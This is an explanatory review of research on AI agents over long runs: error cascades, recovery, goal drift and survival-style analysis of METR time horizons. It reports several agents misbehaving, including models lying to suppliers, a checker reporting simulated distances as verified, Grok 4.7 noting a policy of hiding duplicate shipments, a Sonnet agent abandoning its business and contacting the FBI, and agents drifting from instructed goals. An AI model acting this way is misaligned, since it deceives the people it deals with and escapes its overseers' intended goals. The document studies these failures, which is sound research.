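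An agent can undo a mistake and still run out of steps. Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a household text game, where agents had at most 50 steps. The game includes a planner that calculates how many steps remain to the goal, so every move could be judged exactly. After a first error, the number of steps remaining returned to its level before the error in 60% of runs with Qwen3.5-9B and 63% with Llama-3.1-8B. Yet only 10% and 8% of the runs with an error went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the error. A higher step limit might therefore turn many of these failures into successes, although they did not test one.

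Agents often ignore evidence that could have helped them recover. Wang and colleagues had the language model Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of those runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure became visible, and in 60 of the 68, no agent acted on it. One agent assigned to check results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified. Agents tried some response in 34 runs, usually a new plan or another attempt, but none fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it.

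That sample contains only failed runs, so it excludes cases where agents used contrary evidence successfully, and the study can't show how often such evidence leads to recovery. Wang and colleagues also don't report checking the annotations against those of human annotators using the same instructions.

Research agents, which search the web and write up an answer, can make errors along the way and still reach the right answer. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 runs by three models on 465 tasks. They divided each run into spans, stretches of work with one local aim, such as finding a source or comparing candidates. Language models proposed which spans contained errors, and human experts made the final decisions. At least one span contained an error in 97.3% of failed runs and 36.9% of successful ones. These figures imply that about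 27% of runs with an error still ended in the right answer, close to the overall recovery rate in Rahman and colleagues' collection.

However, the 27% is not quite a recovery rate. Wang, Feng and colleagues did not count mistakes that the agent had corrected. The errors they counted are mainly claims that the agent relied on without enough support, and such a claim can be true. In one run, the agent correctly named a student essay although its evidence did not establish the answer.

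The two studies also differ on how often failed runs contain an error, with 97.3% for the research agents and 57% for Rahman and colleagues' agents. Part of the difference probably comes from the definitions. The research-agent study counts presenting an unsupported answer as an error, so nearly every wrong answer comes with one. The experts could also see the correct answer while they labelled the spans.

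### Causation or hard tasks

Differences between runs (heterogeneity) could in principle produce all of the strong clustering of errors in Rahman and colleagues' records, even if no mistake causes another. Suppose that 14% of computer-use runs are so hard that the agent has a 68% chance of getting each step wrong, and that in the other 86% the chance is 2%. In both groups, the chance is the same whatever happened on earlier steps. Pooled, these runs have an error rate of about 5.3% after a correct step and 58% after a wrong one, which is what Rahman and colleagues measured.

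One way to reduce this problem is to compare runs by the same model on the same task. Lee (2026) did this in *Capable but Unreliable*, using records from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents use software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. The records cover 22 models and 108 tasks, with three attempts at each. Of the model-task combinations with all three attempts, 515 (22.5%) had both successes and failures. Neither the task's difficulty nor the model's general ability can explain the different outcomes.

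The Toolathlon records do not mark individual steps as right or wrong, so Lee measured how far each run departed from the usual way of doing the task. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, leaving out runs by models from the same family. A call to any other tool counted as off-path. After an off-path call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path, compared with a baseline rate of 18.1%. The increase was 24.7 points in runs that failed and 20.7 in runs that succeeded.

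Lee estimated these increases within each run, so they do not come from some runs being harder overall. A difficult stretch within a run could still cause several off-path calls in a row. An off-path call is not necessarily an error, because the agent may have found another good route that takes several calls to unlisted tools. The measure also misses some errors, such as calling the usual tool with the wrong file name. The result therefore shows that departures from the usual tools persist, but not that one mistake makes another more likely.

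The ALFWorld records have both repeated attempts and exact labels. Lin and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B through 134 games, with an average of three to four attempts per game. They compared attempts at the same game and calculated the correlation between having made no error so far and getting the next step right. This correlation would be zero if errors were linked only because some games were harder than others.

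| What counts as a correct step | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The move does not lead further from the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| The game accepts the move | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| The move leads closer to the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

All of the correlations are positive, although Lin and colleagues could not distinguish Llama's 0.021 from zero. So even the same agent in the same game is more likely to err if it has erred before. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the definition of a correct step. Agents passed the most lenient test on nearly every step (96% of steps for Llama), which leaves few errors to correlate.

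Game difficulty accounts for much of the dependence. Under the lenient definition, Qwen's correlation was 0.079 across all games but less than half that, 0.035, among attempts at the same game.

Repeated attempts still do not isolate the effect of seeing earlier mistakes. Two attempts at one game start in the same room, but an agent that puts an object in the wrong place then faces a harder situation. Its next error may come from the state of the room rather than the mistakes recorded in its context. Only experiments that add mistakes to an agent's history or remove them can separate these causes. So far, these experiments have used simpler tasks or measured recovery instead of the error rate at the next step.

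Whatever the cause, an error rate of 40% or 58% after a wrong step is above the 1/6 limit for majority votes with independent faults.

### Early mistakes or gradual decline

Several of these studies found that runs go wrong early, which seems to contradict the idea that agents get worse over a run. The table shows where the first mistake occurred in runs that had one. For Wang and colleagues' study, it shows the earliest mistake that contributed to the final failure.

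| Runs | Typical position of the mistake |
|---|---|
| Multi-agent systems (Wang and colleagues) | 18% of the way through (median) |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B (Lin and colleagues) | 20% (average) |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B (Lin and colleagues) | 35% (average) |
| Computer use, failed runs (Rahman and colleagues) | Step 7 (median), in runs with a median of 24 steps |
| Software engineering, failed runs (Rahman and colleagues) | Step 14 (median), in runs with a median of 23 steps |

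Early first mistakes are compatible with a constant hazard, because a run can make its first mistake only once and most error-prone runs make it early. With a hazard of 5% at every step of a 50-step run, half of the runs that contain a mistake make their first one within about 12 steps, a quarter of the way through. A slowly rising hazard could also put most first mistakes in the first half. A mistake may also lengthen the run as the agent tries to repair it, which moves the mistake's relative position towards the start.

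The choice of which mistake to record also matters. Wang and colleagues' annotator looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure. In 88 of the runs, taken from the Who&When collection, human annotators had already marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The two marked steps were at most one step apart in 59% of these runs. In 37 runs, Wang and colleagues' step came earlier, usually because the plan already contained a wrong assumption that the agents later acted on.

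In 34 of the 95 runs, the annotator also found a second fault, independent of the early mistake, that contributed to the failure. Some faults came from outside the agents. In 26 of 58 Who&When runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those 26 the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

Lee argues instead that agents drift away from the solution gradually, and that no single early decision causes them to fail. At 10%, 25% and 50% of the way through, successful and failed attempts at the same task had stuck to the usual tools to about the same degree. The difference became distinguishable from zero only at 75%, and it was largest at the end.

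The measure may detect mistakes late because it records which tools an agent has used. An agent that forms a false belief early but keeps using the usual tools will look fine until the belief leads it to use an unusual one. The difference halfway through was also small and uncertain, not clearly zero. Lee's own example looks more like an early turning point. On a task that involved creating a project milestone, GLM-4.6 finished one attempt in six calls. In a failed attempt, it made the same first five calls, used a different tool for the sixth, and then made 32 more off-path calls. The sixth call came 16% of the way through the 38-call run.

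The kind of work an agent does also changes during a run, which can make the agent seem to get worse. Research agents made errors in only 2.9% of the spans where they searched for information, but in 60.5% of those where they chose between candidates and 51.8% of those where they wrote the final answer. If such choices made up 5% of the spans early in a run and 30% later, and searches made up the rest, the overall error rate would rise from about 6% to 20%, even though the agent had not become worse at either activity.

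Wang, Feng and colleagues found that first errors in failed runs were most common near the beginning and near the end. The late peak may come from this change in the work. It may also come from how they defined an error. They counted a failed search or a tentative guess only once the agent relied on it, and agents mostly do that when they make a decision.

To show gradual decline, a study would have to compare the first-error hazard for the same kind of step at different points in a run. The labelled spans would allow this comparison for research agents. Rahman and colleagues' step labels could allow it for software and computer use if someone first sorted the steps by kind.

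### Finding a mistake before it spreads

If mistakes cause further mistakes, a system could prevent some of the later ones by catching the early ones. To bring the error rate after a wrong step below 1/12, a check would have to catch 86% of wrong steps in software engineering and 94% in computer use, according to the two-state chain's formula for corrected steps. These figures are optimistic if the task itself is hard.

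Rahman and colleagues tested how well six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could find the first mistake in a failed run after reading all of it. The highest success rate was 26.8% in software engineering, 32.3% in computer use and 63.2% in biology, where runs were much shorter. The models often came close. For example, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of software runs but came within three steps of it in 48.7%.

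The models seemed better at judging whether a run contained a mistake at all, but much of that success came from the large share of failed runs in the benchmark. Rahman and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of failed runs that a model flags with the share of flagged runs that did fail. The best scores were 70% in software engineering and 88% in computer use, while a judge that called every run a failure would score about 68% and 86%. The best model clearly beat that strategy only in the biology runs, where it scored 80% against 54%.

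Rahman and colleagues used the step labels to train Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, to judge each step of a run. Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the large models did. It can also choose the most promising of several finished attempts at a task. Choosing among five attempts raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, choosing among three attempts raised it from 75.6% to 78.0%. Choosing among finished attempts does not lower the error rate within any of them, so these gains do not show that Scout could stop a mistake from spreading during a run.

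Another option is to abandon a run that seems to be going badly. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that had kept least closely to the usual tools by the 75% mark would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points, from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee calculated this from a statistical model, without restarting any runs, and assumed that restarted runs would keep to the usual tools as closely as successful ones do. Since the average success rate in these combinations of model and task was about 49%, an ordinary restart would probably bring only about half that gain. The method also requires several earlier successes on the same task to establish which tools are usual.

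Returning to a saved point just before the mistake would often not be enough to rescue a run. Wang and colleagues' annotator judged that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would probably have repeated it.

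## Changes in behaviour over very long runs

Most of the runs in these records lasted a few dozen steps. Over thousands of steps, an agent may also drift and end up with a different goal or different habits than it started with. Researchers often test for this with simulated businesses, because the goal stays the same, the daily work is simple, and a run can last as long as their budget allows.

### A vending machine run by a language model

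In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had nine language models each run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. The agent found suppliers on the web, ordered goods by email and told a second agent to fill the machine, set prices and collect cash. It could read only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history but could also keep notes. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens, which must count the same history again each time the model read it.

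Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218 over five runs. A person who did the same job for five hours reached $844. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and all nine models had runs that went badly wrong.

Many of the failures began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent ordered the second agent to stock the machine, although the goods would arrive only later in the day. The second agent reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents reacted in other ways:

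- In its shortest run, Sonnet announced that the business had closed, reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime, and answered later reminders to continue by stating that the business no longer existed.
- In its worst run, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which the software could not execute, and did nothing for about 1,300 messages.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and then sent the supplier daily legal threats, with a deadline that shrank from 30 days to one second.

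Agents rarely recovered from such episodes. In one exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up around message 245. More than 800 messages later, it noticed the date on an old delivery email and started selling again.

An agent that has stopped doing its job gets nearly every step wrong for hundreds of steps, so even rare such episodes violate the error bound that redundancy proofs rely on.

### Whether a full memory caused the breakdowns

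Context degradation could explain why agents failed late in a run. To test this, Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model stopped selling with the day its 30,000-token window filled. The table gives averages over each model's runs.

| Model | Window full (day) | Sales stopped (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
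| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input length cannot be the sole cause of the decline. The correlation is weak support for this, because it would be 0.81 without one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Even a high correlation would not show that a full window causes failure, since both happen later for an agent that uses few messages per simulated day.

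The order of events is better evidence. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled, and o3-mini for 34. The input stops growing once the window is full, so it was no larger when they stopped selling than it had been during those days. GPT-4o mini also declined when its window held only 10,000 tokens.

Length may still have contributed, because GPT-4o mini did worse with larger windows. Once the window is full, each new message also pushes out an old one, so the agent can lose track of an order that it has not written down. All the windows were much smaller than the 100,000 tokens or more that these models could accept, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that fill the whole context.

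### Newer models over a simulated year

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since released a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a run covers a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and customers demand refunds, but agents also get better tools for notes and reminders. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs. The best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline. But a model that declined would be unlikely to score among the best, so this doesn't show that newer models in general have stopped declining.

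An agent's performance can also be mediocre throughout a run. Epoch AI's short description of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, ranked only 12th. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the model recalled the paper about the test and repeatedly raised the possibility, throughout the year, that someone was testing it. It treated supplier failures and complaints as possible tricks, placed small orders and bargained weakly. Its low score therefore seems to come from constant caution rather than a change during the run.

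The same applies to some of the dishonesty in these runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 sent a supplier invented prices on day 6 of one run and on day 200 of another, so its lies did not appear only after months of trading, which would have suggested drift. Finding out whether the models lied more often as the runs went on would require counting the lies month by month.

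*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares early and late performance in an agent that runs 20 vending machines from one warehouse for 180 simulated days. The study tested five models from 2026, three times each. In 13 of the 15 runs, daily growth in assets was lower on days 136–165 than on days 16–45.

Shi and colleagues warn that this does not show that the agents' decisions got worse, because conditions and stock levels also changed. All 15 runs used the same simulated world and random seed, so a single poor season could have slowed most of them at once. One could test whether the decisions got worse by having a fresh agent take over on day 136 and comparing its results with the original agent's.

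Individual runs contain clearer signs of agents repeating mistakes. Between days 136 and 169, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, although the warehouse already held 2,158 units of one product that was not selling. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash made four restocking requests that the software rejected for lack of stock, and the model then corrected them. On day 168, it made the original four requests again. Shi and colleagues present these as examples and do not estimate how common such errors are.

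Andon Labs has also moved from simulated businesses to real ones, in *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses for 77 hours. All 15 lost money. A new business can easily lose money in its first three days, so these losses are not evidence of drift.

### Pressure to abandon a goal

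The business tests measure profit, which can fall for many reasons. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift more directly. Their agent manages investments for a fictional firm, and its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) sets one goal, either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. For 30 steps, each representing a quarter of a year, the agent receives news articles and emails from staff and investors containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to adopt it.

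Every stock serves one goal or the other, so the agent's purchases show which goal it is following. The drift score is the share of the budget that goes into the right stocks without pressure, minus the share that goes into them under pressure. If these shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2.

Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, with 20 random seeds. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Drift fell significantly for every model when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with suitable supporting software, then kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

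The drift score at each step covers all investments so far, so it can rise gradually even when the agent's behaviour changes suddenly. Suppose an agent with the same budget every quarter follows its goal for 10 quarters and then abandons it completely. Its score is 0 after 10 quarters, 0.5 after 20 and 0.67 after 30. Averaging runs that switch at different times smooths the curve further.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o mini and newer models. They scored the portfolio at each step from 0 (all the money in the right stocks) to 1 (all of it in the wrong ones). GPT-4o mini drifted again. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

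The newer models did less well when they took over a run in which another model had already drifted from its goal. Menon and colleagues had each of them continue the same drifted GPT-4o mini run for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking usually identified the right goal but struggled to follow it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the goal, and GPT-5-mini did so only with the more explicit of two prompts. The effect of an inherited history differed in a simulated emergency room.

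A model's own history can also outweigh its instructions. In another test, Menon and colleagues let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while Claude with thinking switched to the new one. The models that didn't switch may have overlooked the edit or followed the pattern of their earlier actions.

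Whether drift levels off depends on how readily an agent returns to its goal. In the two-state chain, an agent with a 1% chance of abandoning its goal at each step and a 10% chance of returning to it ends up off its goal about 9% of the time. If it never returns, it will be off its goal in nearly every long run. GPT-5.1 returned quickly, which suggests its drift would level off at a low rate. Qwen3-235B might keep drifting once it had started, but ten steps are too few to confirm either prediction.

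### Estimating a hazard step by step

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) estimates how the risk of abandoning a commitment changes from step to step. It adapts the marshmallow test, a psychological experiment on delayed rewards. At each of 20 steps, the agent either waits or takes one marshmallow, which ends the run. If the agent waits to the end, it gets two. Eight models produced 84,540 runs under 64 combinations of conditions, such as whether the agent played a child or an adult.

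The hazard at each step is the share of agents still waiting that take the marshmallow at that step. Out of every 1,000 agents, about 62 took it at the first step, a hazard of 6.2%. Of the remaining 938, about 824 waited to the end, so the later hazard averaged roughly 0.7% per step.

To allow for differences between runs, Bogdanov and colleagues fitted the formula

log(h/(1 − h)) = αₜ + βX

Here h is the hazard at step t, X describes the model and the conditions, and β gives their effects. The term αₜ has a separate value for each step, so it can rise or fall in any pattern. Playing a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of taking the marshmallow by 8.65.

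The formula uses the same αₜ for every model, so it can't show that some models are more likely to stop waiting early in the run and others late. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore plotted the share of agents still waiting after each step for each model. The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku and highest at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small had a second period of higher risk late in the run. Pooling the models would hide these late rises, especially because the most impulsive agents leave at the first step.

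The rules allow the agent to take the marshmallow at any time, so taking it is not an error and the results don't provide a per-step error rate. The agents could also see the step number. Having fewer steps left before the larger reward could lower the hazard even if their tendency to give up stayed the same.

The same method could test for persona drift, in which an agent gradually stops playing the character it was given. Bogdanov and colleagues estimated a single effect for each persona over the whole run. If they let that effect vary by step, a shrinking gap between the child and adult personas might mean the instruction was losing its influence. But the gap would also shrink if the most impulsive "children" left early, so a better test would measure, without ending the run, how childlike the agents' answers were.

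Most studies of long runs have far less data. Vending-Bench used five runs per model, AutoVend three, and the newer goal-drift experiment ten. If a model stays on course in all five runs, its true chance of derailing could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Ten runs of 30 steps without drift are compatible with a constant drift risk of up to about 1% per step.

### Telling drift from other causes

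Performance could fall late in a run because of drift, earlier mistakes or a long context. An experimenter could separate these causes by copying an agent late in its run and changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from earlier mistakes | Give the unfinished task to a fresh agent, with an accurate account of its current state | The fresh agent does just as badly |
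| Mistakes in the context | Correct the mistakes in the history and in the task itself, keeping the length the same | Performance improves |
| Context degradation | Give a fresh agent an equally long but harmless history | Performance falls by the same amount |
| Drift | Give early and late copies of the agent the same new decision | Late copies consistently favour a different goal or method |

The drift test also needs a comparison with a harmless history of the same length, since late copies might choose differently only because they have more to read. Mistakes caused by length alone should usually be scattered, while a drifted agent may competently pursue the wrong goal.

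These causes can overlap. If a model imitates its own earlier departures from the goal, mistakes in the context cause the drift. The causes are also harder to separate because a fault may not become visible until much later. In the 95 failed multi-agent runs, Wang and colleagues found a median gap of 67% of the run's length between the first fault and the visible failure. An agent can therefore seem to change late in a run when it is only acting on an early mistake.

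A result from Menon and colleagues shows how damage can resemble drift. GPT-4o mini first invested for low emissions, as instructed, but did not switch properly when the goal changed to profit. Several newer models then took over. They put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the old stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told agents to use the whole budget. But the new purchases fit the profit goal, and a score based only on them would have shown that the models had adopted it.

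Andon Labs made a similar distinction when counting lies. Models often misremember prices, so it counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Without this rule, more forgetting late in a run could have been counted as more lying.

### What survives in notes and summaries

Clearing an agent's context should remove any drift that depends on imitating old messages, but notes and summaries can carry the changed behaviour into the new context. For example, during a Vending-Bench 2 run, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes. If it read that note after a reset, it would start hiding them again, even though the messages that led to the policy were gone.

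Notes have no such effect if the agent doesn't read them. In the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary each day but never retrieved any of them. An agent can also fail to keep a useful lesson. GLM-5.3-Flash repeated its rejected requests five days after correcting them, even though it had a notebook that survived when the software shortened its context.

A summary could weaken drift by leaving out the series of bad decisions that the next model would otherwise imitate, or strengthen it by recording the agent's new aim as if the user had chosen it. Menon and colleagues gave the next model full histories, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

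A direct test would continue each drifted agent's run in three ways: from the full history, from the agent's own summary, and from the original instructions with an accurate list of current holdings. If agents did worse with their own summary than with the original instructions and the list, the drift would probably be continuing through the summary. Repeating the instructions next to the summary might not prevent this, since two models in the edited-prompt test kept pursuing their old goal even with the new instructions in their context.

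## Why failure rates appear to fall with task length

In many of the experiments and records so far, agents erred more after a mistake, and some also did worse as their context or chain of work grew. Yet judging by success rates on tasks of different lengths, the chance of failing in each additional minute of work appears to fall as tasks get longer. This pattern comes from comparing different tasks, which can show a falling failure rate even if the rate rises within every run.

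### Time horizons

Most of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's horizon as about four minutes.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and has each agent try every task several times. It then fits a curve to the agent's results:

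success rate = 1/(1 + (t/T)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, T is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. This is a log-logistic curve. The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models' horizons had been doubling about every seven months. A year later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had nearly saturated METR's tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

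METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

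### From a constant hazard to a falling one

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (May 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for METR's results: an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. This is the p^n forecast with human minutes in place of steps, and it makes an agent's 50% horizon its half-life, as in radioactive decay.

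The constant-hazard model also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

Ord abandoned the constant hazard in February 2026, in response to a new analysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis, which studies how long things last before they fail. With T again as the 50% horizon, the success rate on tasks of length t is

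S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

and the hazard per minute is

h(t) = (k ln 2/T)(t/T)^(k−1)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant, which gives the curve Ord first proposed. The hazard rises with task length if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concludes that the hazard falls because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The estimates clustered around 0.6, which means the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the length doubles. For people, k was about 0.37.

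The table shows what these values imply for agents and people with the same 50% horizon.

| Length of task | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower k therefore raises success rates on long tasks and lowers them on short ones. The value of k changed little between older and newer models. Horizons grew because newer models had a lower hazard at every task length.

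A low k fits the human figures well. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A constant hazard predicts 6% at 12 hours, and k = 0.37 predicts 22%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting mistakes. But the human curve pools people of differing ability, and pooling alone can make a hazard seem to fall, because the weaker people tend to fail first. Each AI model has its own curve, so this form of pooling does not affect the agents.

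METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, as Ord acknowledges. METR (2026) later tested how well several curves predicted an agent's results on groups of related tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's usual curve, and a log-logistic curve with the same β for every model did best. The choice of curve matters little for the direction of the hazard, because the log-logistic hazard also falls once tasks are long enough, and falls at every length if β is 1 or less.

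The choice of curve matters much more for an agent that must almost never fail. The 99% horizon is about one twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the log-logistic curve, and the data are not enough to tell which is right. Ord slightly favours the Weibull curve as more plausible, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". The value of k in the Weibull curve also makes a large difference. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon would be 35 minutes if k were 1, and about two minutes if k were 0.6.

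METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Minutes of human work are not steps

Survival analysis usually follows the same machine or patient until it fails, but METR calculates its horizons only from whether each run succeeded. To estimate a hazard from them, Ord and Hamilton in effect treat a two-hour task as a one-hour task followed by another hour of similar work. This attributes any difference in success rate between the two lengths to the hazard of the second hour.

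But the two-hour task is a different task, and its first hour may be easier or harder than the one-hour task. The calculation also can't show when a run went wrong. A fatal mistake in the first minute of a two-hour task lowers the success rate at two hours, and a mistake that the agent corrects doesn't affect it. So a falling hazard in these data does not imply that the hazard of a first error falls within runs.

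The number of steps an agent takes also need not grow in proportion to the time the task takes a person. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, found that document-processing tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take people just as long need 15 to 25. An agent can load in one call a long report that takes a person an hour to read.

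If the number of agent steps grows more slowly than the time a person needs, that alone could produce Hamilton's result. Suppose a task that takes a person ten times as long requires only four times as many steps from an agent. The number of steps then grows roughly as t^0.6, where t is the task's length in human minutes. If every step carries the same risk of failure, the success rate is a Weibull curve in t with k = 0.6.

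Even a hazard that rises with each step could appear to fall when task length is measured in human time. If the number of steps grew with the square root of human time, an agent with a Weibull k of 1.2 in steps would have a k of 0.6 in human minutes. Interpreting k requires knowing how the number of steps grows with human time across METR's tasks.

### Easy and hard tasks in the same data

Differences in difficulty between tasks can also make a pooled hazard fall. Suppose an agent fails at 1% of steps on half of its tasks and at 10% of steps on the other half, and any failure ends the run. At the first step, the pooled hazard is 5.5%. Runs on the hard tasks tend to end sooner, so easy tasks make up a growing share of the remaining runs. After 50 steps, 61% of the runs on easy tasks are still going, compared with 0.5% of those on hard tasks, and the pooled hazard is 1.1%.

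The failure rate can even rise in every run while the pooled rate falls. In the last row of the table, the failure rate doubles over the first 50 steps on both kinds of task, from 1% to 2% on one and from 10% to 20% on the other.

| | First step | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks as a share of surviving runs (constant hazards) | 50% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
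| Pooled hazard, if each run's hazard is constant | 5.5% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Pooled hazard, if each run's hazard doubles | 5.5% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

A Weibull curve fitted to either set of runs would have k below 1. Ord noted in 2025 that some tasks may be easier than others per minute of human time, so the hazard could be constant for each task without appearing constant across the whole collection.

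METR's tasks do differ in this way. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, two attempts at a task picked at random from the whole range would both fail 42% of the time. Independent attempts with the same average success rate would both fail only 25% of the time, so voting among copies would help less than the average success rate suggests.

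Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI systems, allowing difficulty to vary among tasks that take humans the same time. On average, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose steadily outside that range. An agent's success rate would therefore fall little between 2 and 30 minutes, which looks like a low hazard. This pattern probably has more to do with which tasks METR chose than with how agents behave after the second minute of work.

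Unexpected failures on very easy tasks may also lower the estimate of k. METR tested their effect on Claude Opus 4.6 by recalculating its horizons as if it had succeeded in every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. This raised the 80% horizon from about a tenth of the 50% horizon to more than a fifth, closer to the one third that a constant hazard predicts. Part of the apparent fall in this model's hazard therefore comes from failures on tasks so short that run length can hardly explain them.

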